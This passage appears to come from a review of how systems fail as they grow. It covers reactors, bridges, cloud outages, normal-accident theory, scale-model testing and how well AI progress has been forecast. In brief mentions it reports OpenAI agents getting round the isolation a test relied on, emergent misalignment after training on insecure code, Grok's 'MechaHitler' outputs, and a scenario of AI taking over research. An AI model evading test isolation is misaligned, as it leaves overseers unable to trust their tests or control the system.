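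Two cases fit none of the five. The first is the 84-tile lattice, which has no feedback and in which nothing grows gradually from negligible to important. The second is exact-match scoring that makes steady improvement look sudden, where the problem is the measurement and the model may have done nothing unusual. A category loose enough to include both, such as "the small version was a poor guide", would include every failed extrapolation. The insecure-code result fits only as an untested condition, and the developers created that condition by further training, which they could have done at any size.

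### Warnings that nobody used

Six of the cases are failures of systems in use: T2, the two bridges, the Internet, Amazon's cloud and OpenAI's agents. In all six, someone had described the mechanism or seen a milder version of the problem before the failure.

In the 1970s, the British sociologist Barry Turner found that unheeded warnings came before the disasters he studied, and he called such accidents "failures of foresight" (Downer, *Anatomy of a Disaster*, 2010). *Barry Turner*, an article about his work, describes an "incubation" stage in which the warnings accumulate until some event sets off the disaster.

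The pattern may look stronger than it is because of how people investigate accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow argues in an encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal*, that investigators who find conditions A and B after an accident blame A and B, but nobody examines the plants that had both and ran safely. Bridges in the 1930s illustrate the problem. The Golden Gate Bridge undulated slightly in the wind, and the Thousand Islands Bridge had oscillations that Sibly and Walker considered potentially destructive, but neither fell. An engineer who had treated every such movement as a sign of collapse would have been wrong more often than right.

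Still, the warnings justified a test, and engineers failed to act on them for several reasons. Some thought the warnings applied only to a different kind of structure. In 1941 the magazine *The Engineer* wrote that nobody had realised the forces that wrecked lighter, shorter suspension bridges would affect one as large as Tacoma (Excell, *This week in 1941 failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge*). Footbridge engineers likewise regarded the swaying of road bridges under crowds as an anomaly (Petroski, *American Scientist*).

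A record of success can also outweigh a warning. Petroski describes the inspector who passed the Dee Bridge in 1846. He opposed its type of iron girder but virtually admitted that he had approved the bridge because so many apparently successful girders of that type already existed. The bridge fell the next year. T2's owners had warnings from their own plant, and each time they adjusted the process and carried on. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls the gradual acceptance of such signs the "normalization of deviance". Nagle's memo

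 correctly explained the danger for the right kind of network, but nobody was obliged to act on it.

### Are some accidents inevitable?

If accidents usually come with warnings, a careful enough organisation should be able to prevent most of them, but Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that in some systems it can't prevent them all. Interactions in these systems are complex, meaning that parts affect each other in ways operators can't see directly, through feedback loops, shared components or physical closeness. The systems are also tightly coupled, meaning that one step follows another quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack for anyone to intervene.

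His main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Moisture from a blocked filter tripped valves that controlled the cooling water. Backup valves were closed, and a hanging tag hid the light that would have shown this. A relief valve then failed while its indicator light showed that it was working. Operators could easily have handled any one of these failures, but the combination baffled them, and more than half of the reactor's core melted.

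Perrow used "normal" to mean that such accidents are inevitable in the long run, even if they are rare. Extra safeguards can't eliminate them, because each safeguard adds parts that can interact in new ways. He wanted society to abandon the most dangerous of these systems, scale them back or redesign them with more slack. He also blamed size. American power companies adopted a reactor design that the navy had used in a smaller, safer form, and he thought they made it unsafely large to gain economies of scale.

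Critics have mostly attacked Perrow's definitions. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) agree that complexity and coupling matter, but call his definitions vague and object that he classified whole industries instead of particular designs. Perrow conceded in a footnote that he might have inferred an industry's complexity from a rough idea of its accident record, which would make the theory circular.

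The accident record doesn't fit his classification well either. He put aircraft and nuclear weapons in the most dangerous group, but commercial flying is very safe and no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. He ranked mining low, but it has historically been very dangerous. Leveson and colleagues also cite chemical plants as a dangerous part of manufacturing, which Perrow ranked low. That example is unfair to him, because his chart lists chemical plants separately, among the complex and tightly coupled systems.

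In *The limits of normal accident theory*, Hopkins adds that the theory covers only a very small category of accidents. Perrow would not have disputed this, since he considered Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of the Challenger space shuttle avoidable. The theory is also hard to test because, as *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* points out, a record without accidents can't rule out a future one.

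Other researchers, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied what they called high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which run hazardous operations with very few accidents. They attributed this record to technical skill, close attention to small problems and a willingness to learn. Leveson and colleagues doubt that these cases refute Perrow, because air traffic control is loosely coupled by design. Controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. This supports Perrow's view that slack prevents accidents, but it also suggests that designers can often add slack without abandoning the system. Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, finds that the dispute is not fully resolved and that people still criticise its central terms as imprecise.

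T2 fits the high-reliability account better than Perrow's. Its reactor was tightly coupled, since it burst ten minutes after the call about the cooling problem, but one stuck valve or blocked pipe would have been enough to cause the accident without a complex interaction. Perrow called this a component failure accident and regarded such accidents as preventable. T2 also lacked the habit that high-reliability researchers stress most, treating a small failure as evidence of a larger danger.

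Amazon's outage looks more like a normal accident. It began when two copies of a program, each doing its usual job, acted in an unlucky order. Later, a safeguard, the automatic health checks, removed working capacity. AWS was also an experienced operator that already tested its systems at large scale. The trigger was practically impossible to foresee, but a test could have exposed the server manager's weakness. Perrow's argument is therefore more convincing about how such a failure starts than about why it continues.

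Downer proposes another kind of unavoidable accident, the "epistemic accident", in which engineers act on a well-founded belief that turns out to be false. In 1988 an 18-foot section of fuselage tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. The plane's designers had divided the metal skin into 10-inch panels, with strips to stop tears from spreading, and had allowed for cracks of up to 40 inches. Laboratory tests and decades of experience suggested that no crack could grow from undetectable to that length between inspections. But many tiny cracks along a line of rivets joined up abruptly. Investigators also blamed the airline's maintenance, so the accident may have been avoidable. Of the cases in the table, the insecure-code result is closest to Downer's description, because researchers had reasonable grounds to expect narrow training to have narrow effects.

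### What the successful predictions measured

Some predictions in these cases worked well. The ring of cars in Nagoya gave roughly the right density for jams on a motorway, OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss, and Baumann and Starnini predicted how posts would spread among 1,000 agents from the responses of one. In each case, the researchers measured a quantity whose relation to size they knew or could estimate, instead of assuming that a large system would work because a small one had.

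In several of the failures, the useful quantity is a ratio without units, and trouble becomes possible when it passes 1:

| System | Ratio | What can happen above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor at a balance point | Extra heat released per degree ÷ extra heat removed per degree | A small rise in temperature grows |
| Footbridge | Negative damping from walkers ÷ the bridge's own damping | A small sway grows |
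| Database with retries | Load including all possible retries ÷ capacity | A temporary overload can become permanent |
| May's random system | *σ*√(*SC*) | A small disturbance grows |

With 150 walkers on the Millennium Bridge, for example, the ratio would have been about 0.91.

### Testing a model ship

Engineers call such quantities dimensionless and use them to make small models behave like large objects. The two behave alike, apart from scale, if every important dimensionless ratio is the same for both, but engineers usually can't match all the ratios at once.

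A ship's hull meets resistance mainly because it makes waves and because water rubs against it. Gravity governs the waves, and viscosity governs the friction. Each has its own ratio:

Froude number = *v*/√(*gL*)

Reynolds number = *vL*/*ν*

Here *v* is speed, *L* is length, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *ν* is the water's viscosity divided by its density. Suppose a 100-metre ship travels at 10 metres per second, and its model is 4 metres long, or 25 times shorter. Engineers must tow the model at 10/√25 = 2 metres per second to match the Froude number, but at 10 × 25 = 250 metres per second, about the cruising speed of an airliner, to match the Reynolds number. Matching both would require a liquid with *ν* 125 times smaller than water's, and no practical liquid has this property.

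The English engineer William Froude worked around this problem in the 1870s by matching the ship's waves in a towing tank and calculating friction separately. Suppose the model meets 30 newtons of resistance at 2 metres per second, of which 20 are calculated to be friction. At matching Froude numbers, wave resistance grows with the cube of length, so a ship 25 times as long as the model has 25³ = 15,625 times its wave resistance. Friction grows by a smaller factor because the full-sized hull's friction coefficient, calculated with a standard formula, is only about half the model's.

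| Source of resistance | Model (newtons) | Model × 15,625 | Ship, with friction calculated separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waves | 10 | 156,000 | 156,000 |
| Friction | 20 | 313,000 | 153,000 |
| Total | 30 | 469,000 | 309,000 |

Multiplying the whole 30 newtons by 15,625 would overestimate the ship's resistance by about half. Froude's method avoids this error because engineers know that friction in the tank is not to scale and calculate it separately. The method would not correct for a force they had left out.

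Engineers who test bridge decks in wind tunnels make a similar compromise. They match the number of deck widths the wind travels during one twist (about eight at Tacoma) but accept the wrong Reynolds number. Such a test would probably have revealed the Tacoma bridge's flutter.

Tacoma's reviewers could have seen a warning even in a simple ratio. The bridge's span-to-width ratio was more than twice that of the George Washington Bridge, according to Brady, and its deck weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot, compared with 31,000 for the George Washington.

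In T2's case, the important ratio was heat release to heat loss. The Chemical Safety Board nearly matched it in small samples by limiting their heat loss.

### Pilot plants and overload tests

A pilot plant is a working version of intermediate size. T2 skipped this stage and went directly from one litre to about 9,270. A 100-litre pilot reactor of the same shape would have had about a fifth as much wall area per litre as the laboratory vessel, so it might well have shown that the process needed cooling. But a pilot plant with working cooling would not have reached the temperature at which the solvent reacted. To find that reaction, T2 needed a separate test without cooling, on a sample small enough to fail safely. A pilot plant also has to run the process that engineers intend to scale up, which MFG Chemical's intermediate reactor did not.

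In an overload test, engineers push a system beyond its normal load or remove something it depends on. Nagle and his colleagues discovered congestion collapse this way. AWS could have disconnected a test copy of its server manager from DynamoDB until the leases expired, then reconnected it to see whether it recovered. The test would have needed a realistic number of leases, because a manager with fewer to renew might have recovered easily.

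An overload test can also give false reassurance. Petroski describes in American Scientist how 150 people danced on the Solferino footbridge in Paris before it opened in 1999, to a beat chosen to reveal any weakness to vibration. The bridge still swayed on its opening day, and the authorities closed it. Petroski doesn't explain why the test missed the problem. The dancers may have loaded the bridge differently from a walking crowd, or there may have been too few of them. Engineers learn much more from such a test if they measure how quickly the movement dies away.

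### Growing in steps

Engineers can also enlarge a system in steps and decide beforehand what result would make them stop. On the Millennium Bridge, they could have added 25 walkers at a time, measured the damping after each group, and stopped once the walkers had cancelled half of it. By the earlier figures, that would have happened at about 83 people, half the number at which the sway began to grow. At T2, a rule to stop after any unexplained temperature rise would have halted production at Batch 1 and again at Batch 5. OpenAI could have launched more agents only after a small group had failed to find any way to communicate.

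This method also suits rare outputs. If a model answers *N* queries without a harmful output, developers can be 95 per cent confident that the next 10*N* queries will produce no more than about 30 harmful outputs on average. Expanding use tenfold at a time helps only if developers notice the harmful outputs and users keep asking similar questions.

Growing a system in steps works if a warning appears before the failure and people can survive the first failure. The 84-tile lattice gives no warning. Engineers also cannot build half the span of a suspension bridge and see how it behaves. IET's *Safely managing the emergent properties of complex systems* notes that early decisions commit much of a system's lifetime cost, so emergent properties discovered late can be expensive to correct. A stopping rule is easier to follow before the money for the next stage is spent.

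### Steering a system as it grows

All these methods assume that somebody controls the whole system. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell more than 600 points in about ten minutes, then recovered most of the loss within minutes. *Large-Scale Complex IT Systems* attributes this "Flash Crash" to interactions between the automatic trading programs of competing firms, not to a software bug. Each firm could change its program without telling the others, so nobody could have tested the whole market beforehand.

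The article distinguishes two sources of difficulty. Some systems have fixed relationships between their parts, but too many for anyone to understand. This problem grows with size, and better tools can reduce it. In other systems, the relationships themselves change with use, so engineers can't fully analyse them during development. For these, the article recommends research into monitoring for early warnings, estimating the probability that a system is safe, and designing systems so that human operators can help them recover from failures.

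Conventional engineers make components precise and limit how much they can adapt, so that the whole system stays predictable. Krakauer (2019) argues in *Emergent Engineering* that this approach fails for economies, immune systems and other systems whose parts learn or evolve. He proposes instead changing the incentives the parts respond to, tolerating many individual errors and aiming for an acceptable range of outcomes. For example, a vaccine prompts the immune system to develop its own defences, and an auction sets a price without a central planner who knows what each buyer would pay.

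These examples show that steering can work, but Krakauer chose them because they were successes. Developers still test vaccines on progressively larger groups before general use. Steering also takes time. AWS's engineers had hours to try several measures and reduce the load, while T2's operators had ten minutes.

Adaptable components can create new problems. Rushby thinks his diagnosis of such failures is very similar to Perrow's. He recommends keeping components strictly separate and constantly monitoring their behaviour. He also considers giving components more autonomy so that they depend less on each other, but warns that intelligent components may then frustrate the goals of the whole system. OpenAI's agents did this when they used their freedom to get round the isolation that the test depended on.

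## What the cases imply for forecasting large AI models

People who forecast AI often extend past trends, as the bridge designers of the 1930s did. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt argued in 2022 that this method would fail more and more often. His essay series *More Is Different for AI*, named after Anderson's paper, applies the paper's idea to machine learning, in which computers learn from data instead of following hand-written rules.

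### Steinhardt's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. In physics, biology, economics and other fields, an increase in quantity often produces a change in kind.
2. Machine learning has already gone through several changes like this.
3. Forecasters should therefore expect more of them as AI systems grow.
4. Someone who only extends current trends will miss them.

Steinhardt gives four examples from machine learning:

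| Approximate date | What grew | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Computer storage | Learning from data became practical |
| 2015 | Computing power and data | Deep neural networks overtook simpler methods |
| 2020 | Language models and their training data | Few-shot learning appeared |
| 2021 | Length of training | Researchers discovered "grokking" |

In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns to solve new ones. After 1,000 steps on some small mathematical problems, networks answered every training example correctly but almost no new ones. Their accuracy on new examples began to rise suddenly after about 100,000 steps and was nearly perfect by a million. Someone who stopped at 10,000 steps would have concluded that the networks could only memorise.

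The gaps between the four dates get shorter. Steinhardt concludes that anyone who takes trends seriously should expect them to break more often, which makes pure extrapolation "self-defeating".

Steinhardt also argues that findings from today's systems often hold for very different ones. Researchers discovered in 2013 that tiny changes to an image can make a neural network misclassify it, and in 2022 Steinhardt knew of no neural network without this weakness. From about 2016, researchers also found that networks trained on more general data needed fewer examples to learn a new task, a trend that at its extreme leads to few-shot learning.

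Few-shot learning therefore supports both of Steinhardt's claims. Users could not have guessed from GPT-3's predecessors exactly what it would do with a prompt, but someone who tracked how many examples networks needed would have had a clue. The two claims are compatible if forecasters can work out which findings will carry over to larger models.

### Is biology a fair comparison?

Steinhardt says that looking at other sciences changed his mind roughly as much as the examples from machine learning did. He considers biology the closest comparison, because evolution and training both assemble simple parts into complicated structures that work well but are hard to understand. For example, a fruit fly's eye needs 16,000 cells even though the fly can barely make out objects.

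But evolution produced that eye by changing the design of a smaller one as well as adding cells, whereas developers often enlarge a language model while keeping its design much the same. Some of biology's changes in kind may therefore come from redesign instead of size. Training can still organise a larger model differently inside, though, which makes the comparison better than the difference in design suggests.

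A list of striking changes, like the list of bridge collapses, doesn't show how often growth produces such changes. Training loss, for instance, has fallen smoothly as models have grown.

Steinhardt also considers a comparison with economics, where findings often fail to carry over from one setting to another. He thinks machine learning will do better because researchers can run controlled experiments quickly. They can do so with small models, but developers can usually train the largest ones only once, which makes those models more like economies.

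Steinhardt's main example of findings that carried over is the work of the phage group, biologists who studied viruses that infect bacteria and discovered mechanisms that also operate in humans. One objection is that all life shares a common ancestry, while neural networks do not. Steinhardt replies that nobody could be sure in advance that the findings would carry over to humans, and that bacteria and humans differ in many details anyway. One reader raised the harder problem that the phage group already knew a good deal about humans, while AI researchers have never seen the future systems they want to understand.

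### Are the examples cherry-picked?

Steinhardt admits that his list probably reflects selection bias and recency bias. He still thinks a more careful list would support his view, and he offered to bet on further changes.

The list is evidence that such changes happen, but four dates are too few to estimate how often. The gaps between them are about 20 years, 5 years and 1 year. If each later gap were a quarter of the one before, which is a more precise pattern than Steinhardt predicts, an endless series of changes would have fitted into the four months after the last example.

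The examples also differ in kind. Cheap storage let researchers use an idea that one of them had proposed in 1949, rather than making an existing program behave differently. IBM built its first statistical translation model in 1988. Anyone who knew how much text the method needed could have made a rough forecast from the falling price of storage. Grokking, by contrast, happens within a single network that stays the same size.

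### What use is it to expect surprises?

In 2022, Steinhardt's argument gave a reason to expect strange failures in later models, but it can't be used to predict which new ability will appear next or when. Nobody could have used it to predict the specific failure that Betley and colleagues found when they trained models on insecure code.

Forecasters can use these cases to widen the range of outcomes they consider. Suppose the trend on a test predicts a score of 13 per cent next year. Preparing for a score above 50 per cent would cost $1 million, and being caught unprepared would cost $50 million. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance of such a score is more than 2 per cent. A forecaster who trusts the trend might put that chance at 0.1 per cent and do nothing, but one who has seen scores jump on one test in ten would prepare, even without knowing what might cause a jump.

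Forecasters can get that frequency from past tests. *AI forecasting one year in* is Steinhardt's review of an early set of forecasts, and one of its readers pointed out that the best score on the LAMBADA language test had risen from 7.3 to 49 per cent within a year of the test's publication. But this approach requires a score to forecast. If nobody has thought of a behaviour, forecasters have no range to widen, and the argument supports only general precautions such as scaling up in steps.

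Steinhardt also recommends giving more weight to philosophical arguments and thought experiments. He thinks most researchers give them about 5 per cent of the weight in a forecast, and he would prefer something closer to half. When a reader objected that he had given no evidence that these methods lead to better predictions, he replied that he wasn't claiming they were superior, only that they had different strengths.

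### Forecasts of scores

In 2021, Steinhardt's research group paid forecasters to predict the best scores on four benchmarks, a project he discussed in the talk *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (2022). One benchmark was MATH, a set of competition problems that his group had helped to create. At the time, the best model solved 6.9 per cent of them. The forecasters expected 12.7 per cent by 30 June 2022, and the result was 50.3 per cent. On MMLU, the exam-style benchmark, they expected 57.1 per cent and the result was about 68. Models improved at recognising images altered to fool them, but slightly more slowly than the forecasters expected.

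The forecasting website limited how wide a range people could enter, which explains part of the error. But Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, to forecast MATH without that limit. The score reached in 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

The model Minerva, released on the day the forecasts came due, raised the best score on the MATH dataset from about 7 per cent to 50.3 per cent. A day earlier, the forecast of 12.7 per cent would have been too high. The longer forecasts were also too low, and their error didn't depend on the timing of one release. The forecasters had expected just over 50 per cent by 2025. Barnett (2021) asked for the best result by the start of that year in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, and the answer was 94.8 per cent.

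Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023. In *AI forecasting two years in*, he reports that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, both close to what he expected. He had correctly identified most of the sources of improvement on MATH but had forgotten that larger models would also train on more data. He acknowledges that two good results are weak evidence of skill, but they show that the next year's progress could be predicted despite the earlier failure.

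A larger tournament in 2022 had 169 participants, some of them experts and some "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting all kinds of events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what later happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
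| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Across all 38 settled questions, including many about climate technology and weapons, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. This is evidence that extrapolation is not self-defeating in general. But many of those questions were about things that change slowly, and AI test scores changed quickly.

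The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* (2026) describes a similar, more recent error. In late 2025 the institute asked a panel to forecast the best AI score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed.

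The benchmark's problems change over time, so later models could score lower on a new set, although the institute says that the answer to its question will now be at least 33 per cent. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' forecast of 14 per cent would have meant about two, three fewer. With so few problems, GPT-5.2's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 62 per cent. The experts' forecast was too low, but this result can't show precisely by how much they underestimated the model.

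### Forecasts that were too fast

Not all forecasts have been too cautious. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research and becoming far more capable than humans during 2027. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that he and his co-authors wanted specific hypotheses even if any particular one was unlikely. The scenario's timeline was close to what its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, considered the median outcome when they began writing.

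In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65 per cent of the pace it had predicted. It had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, to rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but the score reached only 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the forecast of $18 billion.

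The 65 per cent figure depends on how they combined the results. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives 75 per cent, but seven of them concerned computing power, and the authors didn't want those to dominate. The comparison also depends on which version of a prediction counts. Progress in the length of coding task that AI could complete was 4 per cent faster than one of their model's central forecasts but a third slower than the curve they had published, which contained an error. Later in 2026, the AI Futures Project revised the overall pace to between 70 and 90 per cent. It had dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores, so the increase doesn't come only from faster progress.

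Another group did better on scores for the same year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. The table shows their median forecasts for the end of 2025:

| Benchmark | When the survey opened | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
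| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

OpenAI's o3 model raised the FrontierMath score to 24 per cent, and the organisers updated their figures a few weeks into the survey, so some of these forecasters had a better starting point. Even so, of the five forecasts, the one for RE-Bench was almost exact and three others were within 13 percentage points of the actual results.

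They were less accurate about the effects of AI outside tests. They expected three leading AI companies to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2 per cent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6 per cent did.

The record therefore doesn't show that people generally underestimate AI. Forecasts of scores a year ahead can be good if forecasters have recent results and expect rapid progress, but even then individual errors can be large.

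### Forecasts of dates

A date is harder to forecast than a score, because the forecaster also has to decide what level of performance counts as reaching the milestone. The AI Futures Project forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", which it defines as an AI that a leading company would keep even if that meant dismissing all its human programmers. One of its methods starts from the speed-up that AI gives those programmers. If *U* is the speed-up today, *V* is the speed-up at the milestone and *D* is the time in which *U* − 1 doubles, the wait is:

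*D* × log₂[(*V* − 1)/(*U* − 1)]

Kokotajlo's estimates in mid-2026 were a speed-up of 2 today, a required speed-up of 20 and a doubling time of five months. The table shows how the wait changes with other estimates that he discusses:

| Speed-up today | Doubling time | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.5 months | 15 months |
| 2 | 5 months | 21 months |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 44 months |

The wait varies threefold, and the inputs are hard to measure. Anthropic's employees estimated an average speed-up factor of 4 in an internal survey. An experiment by the evaluation organisation METR found a factor between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low. The AI Futures Project tried two other methods and was encouraged that all three gave similar dates. But the forecasters chose the inputs themselves and admit that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

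Their forecasts have also shifted considerably, moving later during 2025 and then earlier. In the three months before the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Revising a forecast is reasonable when new evidence arrives, but a change of more than a year within three months suggests that the date was never well established.

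The forecasts whose dates have passed include both underestimates and overestimates of progress. Superforecasters thought a gold-medal result at the 2025 Olympiad very unlikely. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions* judges mostly false. Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027, but Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave that about a 6 per cent chance. Most of the dates predicted for the most ambitious milestones are still in the future, so nobody has a record of success in forecasting them.

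### Forecasts of new kinds of behaviour

A forecaster can also predict that AI will do something it has never done before. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra named two tasks in each of five areas, one she thought AI had an 80 per cent chance of managing by the end of the year and one she gave a 20 per cent chance. She reviewed these forecasts in August in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

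As she had thought likely, AI systems had completed a Pokémon game and solved every problem at that year's Mathematical Olympiad. They had also proved new theorems, although it was unclear whether they could write a publishable paper unaided. But she found no case of AI planning a child's birthday party from start to finish, and it was still far from being able to plan a wedding.

Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30 to 50 per cent faster than she had predicted, but the count of completed tasks is less decisive. Her probabilities imply that AI should complete about five of the ten tasks by December, and by mid-August it had clearly completed two and arguably four. She also used AI models to help with the scoring and noted that easily specified tasks tend to be easier for AI.

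In 2021, Kokotajlo published a longer forecast of this type, describing AI over the following five years. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he got nearly all of it right, though AI beat humans at the board game Diplomacy about three years sooner than he expected, and the rise in AI-generated propaganda he predicted did not happen. This is a friendly assessment, since its writer helped Kokotajlo write *AI 2027*.

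Predictions about misbehaviour have less support. *AI 2027* predicted that by late 2025 models in public use would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, unless users provoked them. In July 2025, the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The forecast's authors consider this a possible counterexample, because users had prompted some of the behaviour but not all of it.

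Nobody can calculate how often forecasters miss behaviours they never imagined, because people record such behaviours only after seeing them. The evidence consists of individual surprises, such as few-shot learning and the effects of training on insecure code. No forecasting method has yet passed a test of predicting such surprises.
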